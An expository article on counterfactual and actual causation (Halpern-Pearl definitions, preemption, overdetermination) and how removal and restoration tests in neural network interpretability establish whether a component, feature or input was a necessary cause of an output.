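# Counterfactual necessity in causal explanations of neural network outputs, and whether complete causal traces can be had

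## What it means for an event to be a necessary cause of an output

An event is a necessary cause of a neural network's output if the network would not have produced that output without it. The event might be a certain word appearing in the prompt, or an internal quantity taking a certain value partway through the computation. One way to explain an output is to name such events. Philosophers and lawyers developed this idea long before neural networks existed, using cases of fires, shootings and broken bottles, and those cases are still the easiest way to see where it works and where it fails.

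An explanation of this kind needs a definite fact to explain, called the output event. Suppose a language model continues the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The output event could be that the model scored "Mary" above "John". For a credit model, it could be that the risk score was at least 0.5. Even when the output is a number, people mostly want to know why it fell above or below some threshold. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, give the example of a loan applicant who probably cares more about why her credit score is below 700 than about why it has its exact value.

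### A network as a causal graph

Evaluating a causal claim requires a model of what depends on what. This is usually a structural causal model, which is a set of variables joined by equations that give each variable's value in terms of its direct causes. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, divides the variables into exogenous ones, which get their values from outside the model, and endogenous ones, whose values come from the equations. If X = U + Y, and U is 2 and Y is 3, then X is 5. The equation determines X, not Y, so forcing X to be 7 doesn't change Y. Halpern also rules out loops, so the values of the exogenous variables (the "context") determine all the other values uniquely.

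A neural network fits this description unusually well. The input supplies the exogenous values, and the endogenous variables are the activations, the numbers that the network computes along the way. A transformer, the design behind most language models, has a stack of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives from the layers below. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from one word's position to another's. Each position has a residual stream, a list of numbers to which every layer adds its results. The network's final outputs are the logits, one raw score for each word or piece of a word that the model could produce next. In the example above, the logit difference is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and the output event is that this difference is positive.

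The equations are the network's own weights and architecture, so researchers don't have to guess them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a researcher to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. The researcher can observe the network exactly and repeat experiments perfectly, but still lacks understanding, because knowing a few billion multiplications does not explain why the network answered "Mary".

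The basic experiment is an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. In the structural model, this means replacing the equation for X with the constant x and leaving the other equations unchanged. In a network, it means overwriting an activation during a run and then computing the later layers as usual.

### Necessary causes and sufficient sets

In 1748, David Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where similar objects are always followed by similar ones. He then restated this "in other words": "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, pointed out that this is not a restatement, because the first definition is about what regularly follows what and the second is about what would have happened otherwise. Lewis built a theory on the second, counterfactual definition. In that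 theory, when two events both happened, the effect depends causally on the cause if the effect would not have happened without it.

Lawyers know this as the but-for test. In a structural causal model it has an exact form. Take a model M, a context u and an output event φ. Then X = x is a but-for cause of φ if X = x and φ both actually hold, and there is some other value x′ for which

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ

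In words: in this model and context, setting X to x′ makes φ false. "Necessary cause" means the same thing.

Counterfactuals are easier to evaluate in a neural network than in the cases Lewis considered. To say what would have happened, Lewis had to rank possible worlds by their overall similarity to the actual one, and admitted that the ranking was vague. Lewis also had to account for the direction of dependence. A barometer reading depends on the air pressure, but if the reading had been higher, we would sooner conclude that the barometer was broken than that the pressure was different. In a network, we can overwrite an activation while leaving everything upstream unchanged, and we can then run the network once to see what follows. Some vagueness remains in the choice of x′. The definition requires only that *some* alternative value remove the output event, and an activation can take a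 vast range of values, many of which no real input would produce. If any value is allowed, a great many activations will meet the definition.

Sufficiency is a separate property, which a set of inputs or components has when fixing its values guarantees the output event, whatever allowed values the rest take. In logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x. Watson and colleagues note that this does not carry over to causes. For example, oxygen may be a necessary cause of a fire, but the fire is not a sufficient cause of the oxygen.

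Halpern's forest fire shows how far apart the two can come. Lightning strikes a dry forest (L = 1), an arsonist drops a lit match in it (MD = 1), and the forest burns down (FF = 1). In one version of the story either event is enough, so the equation is FF = max(L, MD). In another, it takes both, so FF = min(L, MD). The interventions give these results:

| Intervention | FF when either is enough ("or") | FF when both are needed ("and") |
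|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| L ← 0 | 1 | 0 |
| MD ← 0 | 1 | 0 |
| L ← 0 and MD ← 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the "and" forest, the lightning and the match are each but-for causes of the fire, but neither is sufficient without the other. In the "or" forest, neither is a but-for cause because each is sufficient on its own. The top row is the same for both forests, so someone who only watched the two fires could not tell them apart.

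The "or" forest is a case of overdetermination, where two or more causes act at once and each would have been enough alone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives a simple example in which two neurons feed a third, whose response levels off. Either neuron alone raises the third's activation nearly to its maximum, and both together raise it hardly any further. A researcher who removes them one at a time sees almost no change and may conclude that neither has any effect.

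Some writers use "necessary" to describe frequency across a population rather than dependence in a single case. Watson and colleagues measure the necessity of a factor for an outcome as the share of cases with the outcome in which the factor is present. Suppose lightning and arson each reach half of all forests, independently, and either is enough for a fire. Two thirds of the burnt forests will have had lightning, so lightning scores 2/3. But in a particular forest that had both, lightning fails the but-for test, because arson alone would have burnt it.

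### Actual causes

It is hard to accept that neither the lightning nor the match had anything to do with the fire. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a wider definition of cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern modified it again in a 2015 paper. In the modified version, X = x, where X can be one variable or a set of them, is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions.

- **AC1.** The candidate cause and the output event both actually happened: (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ.
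- **AC2.** Some change to the candidate removes the output event, possibly while one holds certain other variables W at the values w that they actually had: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, for some choice of x′ and W.
- **AC3.** The candidate contains nothing idle: no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2 by itself.

The contingency is the set of variables W, held fixed at their actual values. When the candidate cause is a single variable and there is no contingency, AC2 is the but-for test, so every but-for cause is also an actual cause. AC3 excludes irrelevant events from a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

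In the "and" forest, lightning passes AC1 because both the lightning and the fire occurred. It passes AC2 with no contingency, since setting L ← 0 prevents the fire, and it passes AC3 because a single event has no smaller part. The match passes all three conditions for the same reasons. The lightning and match together also pass AC2, but they fail AC3 because lightning alone satisfies AC2. The lightning and the match are therefore two separate actual causes.

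In the "or" forest, lightning alone fails AC2. The only variable worth holding fixed is the match, which was actually dropped (MD = 1), so the forest burns with or without lightning. The match alone fails for the same reason. Setting both to 0 prevents the fire, but setting only one to 0 does not, so the pair is a single actual cause with lightning and the match as its parts. Halpern suggests that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to a part of a cause in this sense.

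The 2001 and 2005 versions would have named lightning and the match as two separate causes here. They allowed contingencies that never happened, such as a world without the match, and then needed an extra clause to limit the problems this caused. Halpern considers it an advantage of the modified version that it distinguishes the "and" forest from the "or" forest. But there is no proof that one version is right, because the most one can show for a definition of causation is that it is useful. Lewis declined to use overdetermined cases as tests because he lacked "firm naive opinions" about them.

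### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. This is called preemption, where one cause produces the effect but a backup would have produced it if the first cause had been absent. Something similar happens in language models, where attention heads called "backup heads" take over when a researcher removes other heads.

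Write ST and BT for the two throws, SH and BH for "Suzy's rock hits" and "Billy's rock hits", and BS for "the bottle shatters". The equations are:

- SH = ST (if Suzy throws, she hits)
- BH = BT ∧ ¬SH (Billy hits if he throws and Suzy's rock has not)
- BS = SH ∨ BH (the bottle shatters if either rock hits)

Both of them throw, so ST = 1, BT = 1, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1.

| Intervention | Held at its actual value | SH | BH | BS |
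|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | – | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| BT ← 0 | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ST ← 0 | BH = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BT ← 0 | SH = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw fails the but-for test because without it, Billy's rock would have hit and broken the bottle anyway. But Billy's rock did not hit, and AC2 allows us to hold that fact fixed. With BH held at 0, removing Suzy's throw leaves the bottle whole. Suzy's throw therefore meets AC2, with Billy's miss as the contingency, and is an actual cause. By the same argument, her hit, SH = 1, is also an actual cause.

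If Billy hadn't thrown, Suzy's rock would still have broken the bottle, whichever events we hold at their actual values. Billy's throw isn't part of a larger cause either. The bottle would have survived if neither of them had thrown, but Suzy's throw is already a cause by itself, so the pair fails AC3. Woydt, Kersting and colleagues (2026) work through the same example in *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps*. They find that under the but-for test, with nothing held fixed, no single event passes but four pairs do, two of which include Billy's throw. When contingencies are allowed, the only causes are Suzy's throw and Suzy's hit.

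Billy's throw also shows that an event can be sufficient for an effect without causing it. If he throws, the bottle will shatter whether or not Suzy throws. But this holds only if we vary nothing except who throws. If we may also set the hits directly, then setting SH = 0 and BH = 0 leaves the bottle intact despite Billy's throw, so his throw is no longer sufficient. Any claim of sufficiency in a network likewise depends on an unstated assumption about how the rest of the network may vary.

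Lewis also dealt with backups by defining causation in terms of chains. One event causes another if a series of steps leads from the first to the second and each step depends on the one before. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), this definition works when the backup drops out early. If a second assassin lowers his gun on seeing the first pull the trigger, the victim's death depends on the first assassin's bullet in mid-flight, and the bullet depends on the first assassin. The definition fails for Suzy because Billy's rock is still on its way, so her rock in mid-flight is no more necessary than her throw was.

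### The choice of variables

All of this depends on having SH and BH in the model. With only the throws and the bottle, the equation is BS = ST ∨ BT, which has the same form as in the "or" forest, and the two throws are equal parts of one joint cause. Halpern shows that adding three variables to the "or" forest can split its joint cause into separate causes. The variables record whether the fire was started by lightning only, by the match only, or by both. If we hold "lightning only" and "match only" at their actual value of 0 and remove the lightning, there is no fire. Lightning is now an actual cause by itself, and so is the match, although the forest burns in exactly the same circumstances as before.

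Halpern considers this result desirable. If the variables are in the model, then someone cares about the mechanism, and lightning was part of it. The result is harder to accept in a railway example that Halpern takes from the philosopher Ned Hall. An engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. If the model has one variable for the track taken, the flip is not a cause of the arrival. Suppose the model instead has two variables, "went left" and "went right". If we hold "went left" at its actual value (it did not) and undo the flip, the train takes neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause of its arrival.

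In reply, Halpern discounts this verdict because it relies on an abnormal world, one in which the switch points left but the train does not go left. That seems reasonable, but the conclusion that Suzy is the cause also relies on an abnormal world, one in which Billy throws with perfect aim at an intact bottle and misses.

A network's equations determine every activation, but researchers must still choose which quantities to treat as variables. A researcher who treats two attention heads as separate variables can freeze one while changing the other. A researcher who treats the whole layer as one variable cannot, so the two may disagree about what caused the output without either being mistaken.

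### Rival accounts of causation

Regularity theories, which compete with counterfactual theories, descend from Hume's other definition. In the modern form, as Lewis summarises it, a cause is any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that are jointly sufficient, given the laws of nature, for the effect. Lewis objected that such theories struggle to separate real causes from side effects and from preempted backups. Billy's throw, for example, was a preempted backup, but it was also an actual condition that would reliably have led to a broken bottle.

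Another view, associated with the philosopher Wesley Salmon, is that causing something means passing on a conserved quantity, as one billiard ball passes momentum to the next. Mueller finds the idea appealing and can imagine applying it to recurrent networks, which carry a state vector from step to step, but leaves open what the conserved quantity in a transformer would be.

Mueller sticks with counterfactuals for a practical reason. Many of the alternatives exist because counterfactuals are hard to obtain in observational settings such as medicine, where nobody can go back and see how the same patient would have done without the drug. In a neural network, anyone with access to the weights can rerun the same input with one activation changed. This doesn't solve the problem of overdetermination, but it does mean that counterfactual claims about a network can be tested.

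### Sound and complete traces

Explaining how an input led to an output requires a causal trace, not just a list of single causes. A causal trace is a graph of causes that leads from the input through internal events to the output. It is sound if every cause it includes meets the stated definition, and complete if it omits no cause that does. Either property is easy to achieve without the other, since an empty trace is sound and a trace that includes every event in the network is complete.

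Under the modified definition, the trace for the bottle runs from Suzy's throw to Suzy's hit to the shattering, and it is sound and complete. It would be unsound if it included Billy's throw and incomplete if it left out Suzy's hit. Both properties depend on the stated definition of a cause. Someone who recognises only single but-for causes would have to say that the complete trace of the broken bottle contains no causes.

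"Complete" has several other meanings in the same literature, so a result about one is easy to mistake for a result about another.

An algorithm is complete if it finds every answer to the question it was built for. Watson and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound and complete, provided it has the exact probabilities. It finds minimal factors whose probability of sufficiency for an outcome reaches a chosen threshold. These factors may be features of the input, in which case finding all of them does not show what happened between input and output. The algorithm of Woydt and colleagues returns all the actual causes of an event in a fully specified model without loops, so for such models it supplies every cause that a complete trace needs.

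A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation that researchers say produces a given behaviour. It is complete to the degree that it behaves like the whole network when researchers remove the same parts from both. A circuit can score high on completeness and still leave out some causes.

Finally, attribution methods give each input feature a number for its share of the output. People call these methods complete when the numbers add up to the output. Shapley values, from game theory, have this property, which Watson and colleagues list as "efficiency": a baseline plus the shares of all the features equals the network's output exactly. Shares that add up to the output can still fail to show whether a cause was necessary. In the forest fire example, if an absent cause counts as 0 and a fire counts as 1, lightning and the match each get 1/2 in both the "or" forest and the "and" forest, but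 only in the "and" forest was the lightning necessary for the fire.

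## Setting up a removal test

In a removal test, a researcher takes a part out of a working network and checks whether the output event still occurs. The researcher first has to choose the output event, the part to remove, what to put in its place, and whether to start from a run that works or one that fails. Any of these choices can change the verdict on the same part of the same network.

### The output event

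Take the prompt about Mary and John again, and suppose that the intact network favours "Mary" by a logit difference of 3.0. Removing a certain attention head lowers the difference to 1.2. These invented numbers give different verdicts for different events:

| Output event | Intact network | Head removed | Was the head necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" scores above "John" | yes (3.0) | yes (1.2) | no |
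| The logit difference is at least 2 | yes (3.0) | no (1.2) | yes |
| "Mary" gets at least 90% of the probability that the two names share | yes (95%) | no (77%) | yes |

On a harder prompt, where the intact difference is only 0.5, a head with a third of this effect would lower the difference to −0.1 and change the answer to "John". So a weak head can be necessary for the top answer on one prompt while a much stronger head is unnecessary on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that all yes-or-no measures can mislead in this way. Many parts usually contribute to an answer, but the one that happens to push it over the threshold can look like the only one that matters. They prefer to find the relevant parts with graded measures and to use yes-or-no measures only to confirm a hypothesis afterwards.

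The graded measure they trust most is the logit difference. Because layers add to the residual stream, a part can easily shift the logit difference by a fixed amount. But adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability of that answer by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The two measures can also give different results for where in a prompt the important processing happens. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports a ratio for how strongly the effects concentrate on the last token of the subject's name when the language model GPT-2 XL recalls a fact. The ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. With a different way of corrupting the prompt, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference.

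The logit difference can also mislead. When the network wrongly scores "John" above "Mary", any patch that merely damages the network will bring the two scores closer together, which looks like a partial recovery of "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two scores separately.

A third option is to compare the whole output distribution before and after the removal, usually with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

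D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

Here P(w) is the intact network's probability for the word w, and Q(w) is the probability after the removal. Suppose the removal lowers the probability of "Mary" from 60% to 40% and that of "John" from 3% to 2%, while the probability of everything else rises from 37% to 58%. "Mary" is still 20 times as likely as "John", so the logit difference is unchanged, but the divergence is about 0.09. Divergence is sensitive to changes that don't affect the logit difference, including many unrelated to the question.

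Researchers often average a graded measure over many prompts. An average drop of 0.5 could mean that the measure fell by 0.5 on every prompt and no answers changed, or that it fell by 5 on one prompt in ten and those answers changed. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the related point that an average shift in the output doesn't establish necessity on a specific input.

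### The unit

The part being tested can be as large as the whole residual stream at one position or as small as a single neuron. It can also be a single connection between two components, in which case only one later component receives the patched value and the others receive the original. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with large units and then narrowing down.

Neurons and attention heads are parts of the network's architecture, but researchers have to find directions and sparse features. A direction is a fixed pattern across many neurons, and removing it changes the activation only along that pattern. Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary of thousands. To remove a feature, researchers subtract its pattern, multiplied by its current strength, from the activation.

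A small example from Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, shows how much the unit matters. A layer computes

y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄

and the network's decision depends on the sign of y. On every natural input h₁ equals h₂, so the two cancel. With all four neurons at 1, y is 1. If we copy h₂ = 3 from another input, y falls to −1 and the decision flips, so the second neuron looks necessary. If we copy h₁ = 3 as well, y goes back to 1. The pair is unnecessary by this test, although one of its members passed. Grant and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely in practice. Partial cancellation is easier to find, since several studies have found attention heads that consistently work against the right answer.

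### The replacement value

Later layers always need some number as input, so a removed part has to be replaced with something. The replacement can do two kinds of damage, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls deletion and spoofing. A removal test is meant to measure only deletion, the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which makes the network treat the input as a different one or puts the network in a state that never arose in training.

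| Replacement | What goes in | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Whether the output event survives with no contribution from the part |
| Mean | The part's average over many inputs | Dependence on how this input differs from the average |
| Resampled | The part's value on another input, picked at random | Dependence on anything specific to this input |
| Minimal pair | The part's value on a nearly identical input with a different answer | Dependence on the one detail that differs |
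| Noise | The original value, or the original prompt, plus random numbers | Whether the output event survives blurred information |
| Optimised | The constant that does the least damage on average | Dependence on information that no constant can stand in for |

All of these replacements can push the network into states it never reaches by itself. Suppose two neurons have the values x = cos θ and y = sin θ, where the angle θ carries some information. Every pair of values that an input produces lies on a circle of radius 1. If the angles are spread evenly, the mean is the centre, (0, 0), which no input produces. Mean and zero replacement are then the same, and both give later layers a point with no angle. If the output changes, we can't tell whether the network needed this angle or failed only because it never normally receives such a point.

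Resampling both neurons from the same input gives a real point on the circle, but with the wrong angle, so the test may measure the effect of false information instead of missing information. Resampling only one neuron is worse because it can move the pair off the circle. For example, if the input gives (1, 0) and we copy y = 1 from an input at (0, 1), the result is (1, 1), which is well outside the circle. This matters if a later neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1.5), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. On the circle, x + y never exceeds 1.42, so this neuron outputs 0 on every natural input. At (1, 1) it outputs 0.5, so the patch has activated a neuron that had no role in the original output. Adding noise to the two neurons will also usually move them off the circle.

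Minimal pairs limit the problem by changing very little. To study how a network completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", a researcher can patch in activations from "The Louvre is in". This finds the parts that deal with the landmark, whereas an Italian translation of the prompt would find the parts that deal with language. The test misses parts that do the same thing for both prompts, such as any that make sure the answer is a place, though these may be just as necessary. Li and Janson add that researchers must devise a suitable pair for each task, which may be impossible for general behaviour, and that a value taken from a nearly identical input can leak information about the original.

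The result of a removal test that uses noise depends on how much noise is added. One well-known method adds random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt's words, then checks which activations bring back the answer when restored to their original values. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than the original study used, the network can give the right answer even when no activations are restored.

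Li and Janson's own proposal is the optimised constant

a* = argmin E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

where M(X) is the intact network's output on an input X, M(X, a) is its output with the part set to a, and L measures how far apart they are. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement does the average damage of the constants it might pick, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member. For the median component of GPT-2 small, on prompts like the one about Mary and John, the optimised constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as resampling. They conclude that spoofing accounts for most of the damage that the usual methods measure.

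Setting a part to zero therefore often lets it pass the but-for test too easily. A part that still passes when set to its optimised constant, a*, is a much better candidate for a necessary cause. But a* is optimal over a whole set of prompts, so a different value might do less harm on the prompt in question. The formula also does not restrict a* to the network's normal range.

How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component, though Mueller makes an exception for units that are zero by default, such as sparse features. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean replacement for neurons involved in grammar. In five model families with average activations close to zero, the damage from the two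 methods correlated at 0.988 or higher, but in GPT-2, where averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. Mean replacement of the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 7.88% on average, but the same treatment of random neurons, used as a control, lowered it by 5.82%, so most of the damage is not evidence about grammar.

The choice of replacement value mattered less for attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads most important for school mathematics problems lowered performance by 41% when their outputs were replaced with zeros and by 36% when they were replaced with means. Removing five random heads lowered it by about 6%.

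The choice of replacement value matters far more when researchers keep a circuit and replace everything else than when they remove the circuit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that one model, keeping only the selected components, made the same prediction in 33% of cases when the rest were replaced with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. When the researchers instead removed the selected components, the results of the three methods differed by at most seven points. Zeros make the circuit look better because they also delete the components that oppose the answer, so the right word can score higher than in the intact network.

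The choice of replacement also changes how components rank. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests whether the effect of removing one head at a time can identify the backup heads in GPT-2 small. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the score was 0.603 when heads were replaced with zeros and 0.753 when they were replaced with means. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), gradient-based methods that are good at finding important components under patching do much worse under zero replacement.

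### Activations outside the normal range

Grant and colleagues proved a general version of the problem with the circle. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, copying one neuron's value from another input can produce a point outside the disc, r√2 from the centre. The only convex shape that such copying never leaves is a box with sides parallel to the neurons' axes. They also tested three common methods on Llama-type models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching along learned directions. All three moved activations further from the natural distribution than a baseline that compared natural activations with each other.

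Some of this is harmless. If later layers ignore a change, it can't affect the output, however unusual the activation is. It does harm when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which this happens. It takes four numbers and has three hidden units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
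- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

If the sum of the three is positive, the network chooses class A.

| Activation | (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) | (u₁, u₂, u₃) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Class A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Class B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Class B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
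| Class B, first kind, plus the average difference between A and B | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Average of class A | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Adding the average difference turns a B into an A, as intended, but it does so through u₃, which no natural input activates. The last row shows that the average of the two kinds of A isn't an A, as with the centre of the circle.

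A patch can also look harmless on one prompt and change the answer on another. In an extended version of the network, the patched activation gives class A until a number from the context exceeds 0.75, and then gives a third class, C. Without the patch, the network would never produce class C while that number is below 1. Ruling out such changes would require testing the patch in every possible context, which Grant and colleagues call infeasible.

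Some researchers now report the size of the shift. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports it for three kinds of intervention on the Gemma 3 model. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. Between natural activations, the middle 90% of values ran from 0.997 to 1.000 for cosine similarity and from 0.90 to 1.11 for the ratio of lengths. These results are reassuring about gross disruption but less so about hidden pathways. A similarity of 0.991 would meet the reported bound but fall outside the middle 90% of natural values. When all activations point in nearly the same direction, these two measures can also miss a small shift that matters.

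More elaborate distance measures still apply only where the patch is inserted, as *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes, so they may miss a hidden pathway later in the network. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a check for divergent activations, but its documentation says the check doesn't eliminate the problem. Another approach, used in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), is to move activations only along the surface where natural ones lie. In the circle example, that would mean changing θ and recomputing both neurons. This approach requires knowing the shape of the surface first.

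### Removing and restoring

Each test so far has started from a working run and replaced one part's value. When the replacement comes from a corrupted prompt, researchers call this "noising". Noising tests whether the part was necessary. In "denoising", they run the corrupted prompt and replace one part's value with its value from the working run. If the right answer returns, the part was sufficient to restore it, at least for that corrupted prompt.

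These aren't two versions of the same test. Suppose A and B are parts that feed into C, with 1 for a working value and 0 for a corrupted one:

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | How a test gets here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The working run |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Remove A from the working run, or restore B in the broken run |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Remove B from the working run, or restore A in the broken run |
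| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | The broken run |

Removal compares the middle two rows with the top row, and restoration compares them with the bottom row. For the AND gate, the middle rows differ from the top and match the bottom, so removal finds both A and B and restoration finds neither. For the OR gate, removal finds neither and restoration finds both. The two gates have the same structure as the "and" and "or" forests.

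Restoration also tends to find late parts and miss early ones. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". Removal shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Restoration finds only the neuron, because its restored value already contains the results of the earlier steps.

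### AND, OR and additive gates in GPT-2 small

Most methods for finding circuits use only removal, so they tend to miss part of every OR gate. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recovers the missing parts by using both removal and restoration. It also adds a third type of gate, the ADDER, in which each input contributes a separate amount. If A contributes 1 and B contributes 1.5, the output is 2.5 with both, 1.5 without A, 1 without B and 0 with neither, so removal and restoration each find both inputs.

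This gives a simple way to sort the connections between components. A connection found only by removal belongs to an AND gate, one found only by restoration belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate. Chen and colleagues added this sorting to three existing search methods and ran them on GPT-2 small, using the two-name task and two other tasks. As a check, they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing two did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. For OR gates, removing one did little damage.

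The OR gates explain why circuits can vary from run to run. A search that tests connections one by one will drop the first branch of an OR gate because nothing changes, then keep the second because it has become necessary, so the branch that survives depends on the order of testing. Testing in both directions made circuits from different random seeds more similar. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the names task, two circuits differed on average by about 22 fewer connections with one search method and 90 fewer with another. Removing the combined circuits from the network also did more damage than removing equally large circuits found by removal alone.

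The gates fit what was already known about the components. AND gates mostly joined heads with different functions, and OR gates joined heads with the same function, which could substitute for each other. But the sorting assumes that the two searches return the same number of connections. If the removal search returns more, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. The combined circuits also reproduced the network's output only about as well as the removal-only circuits, so Chen and colleagues concede that it is hard to show directly that the combined circuits are better. None of the three gates describes one input blocking another, as Suzy's hit blocks Billy's.

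### Are single-token features necessary?

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran a large removal test on one of the simplest kinds of unit. A single-token feature is a sparse feature that responds to one word or piece of a word and its variants. They subtracted each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages of web text and recorded the change in the logit for its word. They matched each feature with a control, a random feature of another kind from the same dictionary whose average strength was within a factor of two of the tested feature's. A layer passed if removing its single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls did, after correction for the number of layers tested.

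They also measured "recovery" by applying the network's final output step to the activation at the same layer, which ranks words partway through the computation. A feature counted as recovered if, after its removal, its word's average rank was no worse than twice what it had been, with a floor of 5.

| Model | Dictionary | Layers that passed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | res-jb | 1 of 1 | 26.8% |
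| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

Excluding GPT-2 small, where Cho and colleagues tested only one layer, 178 of 208 layers passed. They call the features causally necessary on this basis. The output event they measured was an average fall in a logit, which was often small. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average fall was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter. Among features for ordinary nouns, only 13% changed their word's logit by more than 0.1. Few of these features would be necessary for an event such as "this word was the top prediction".

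Cho and colleagues interpret high recovery as a sign that other features compensate for the missing one. But a feature that contributed little would score just as high, because removing it would hardly change its word's rank.

The LlamaScope dictionaries have the highest recovery, but the table includes them only for Llama-based models, so readers can't separate the effect of the dictionary from that of the model. Gemma-3-1B allows a fairer comparison because it appears with two dictionaries, which divide the same activations into different features. Changing the dictionary doubled the number of layers in which the features counted as necessary, from 9 of 26 to 18 of 25.

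## Testing whether an input feature or a written reasoning step was necessary

Researchers have to construct sparse features, so the result of a necessity test on one depends on which dictionary they use. This is mostly not a problem for inputs, because the fields of a loan application, the pixels of an image and the words of a prompt are already separate variables. Anyone who can run the network can change them, even without access to its weights.

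### Sufficient reasons and contrastive sets

Take a classifier f and an input x made up of n yes-or-no features. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, define two kinds of feature set:

- A set S is a **sufficient reason** if it is a sufficient set of input features, so that keeping their values in x secures the output f(x) whatever the others are.
- A set C is **contrastive** if changing features in C, and no others, can alter the output.

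Suppose a bank's classifier approves a loan if the applicant has a steady income (I) and either owns a home (H) or has a guarantor (G), so that f = I ∧ (H ∨ G). An applicant with all three gets the loan.

| Set | Sufficient reason? | Contrastive? |
|---|---|---|
| {I} | no | yes |
| {H} | no | no |
| {G} | no | no |
| {I, H} | yes | yes |
| {I, G} | yes | yes |
| {H, G} | no | yes |
| {I, H, G} | yes | yes |

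Income is in every sufficient reason, and it is the only feature that changes the output when changed alone. Bassan and colleagues prove that any feature with one of these properties also has the other. If changing feature i alone alters the output, then fixing some or all of the other features doesn't guarantee the output, so every sufficient reason must contain i. If changing i alone doesn't alter the output, then all the other features together form a sufficient reason that doesn't contain i.

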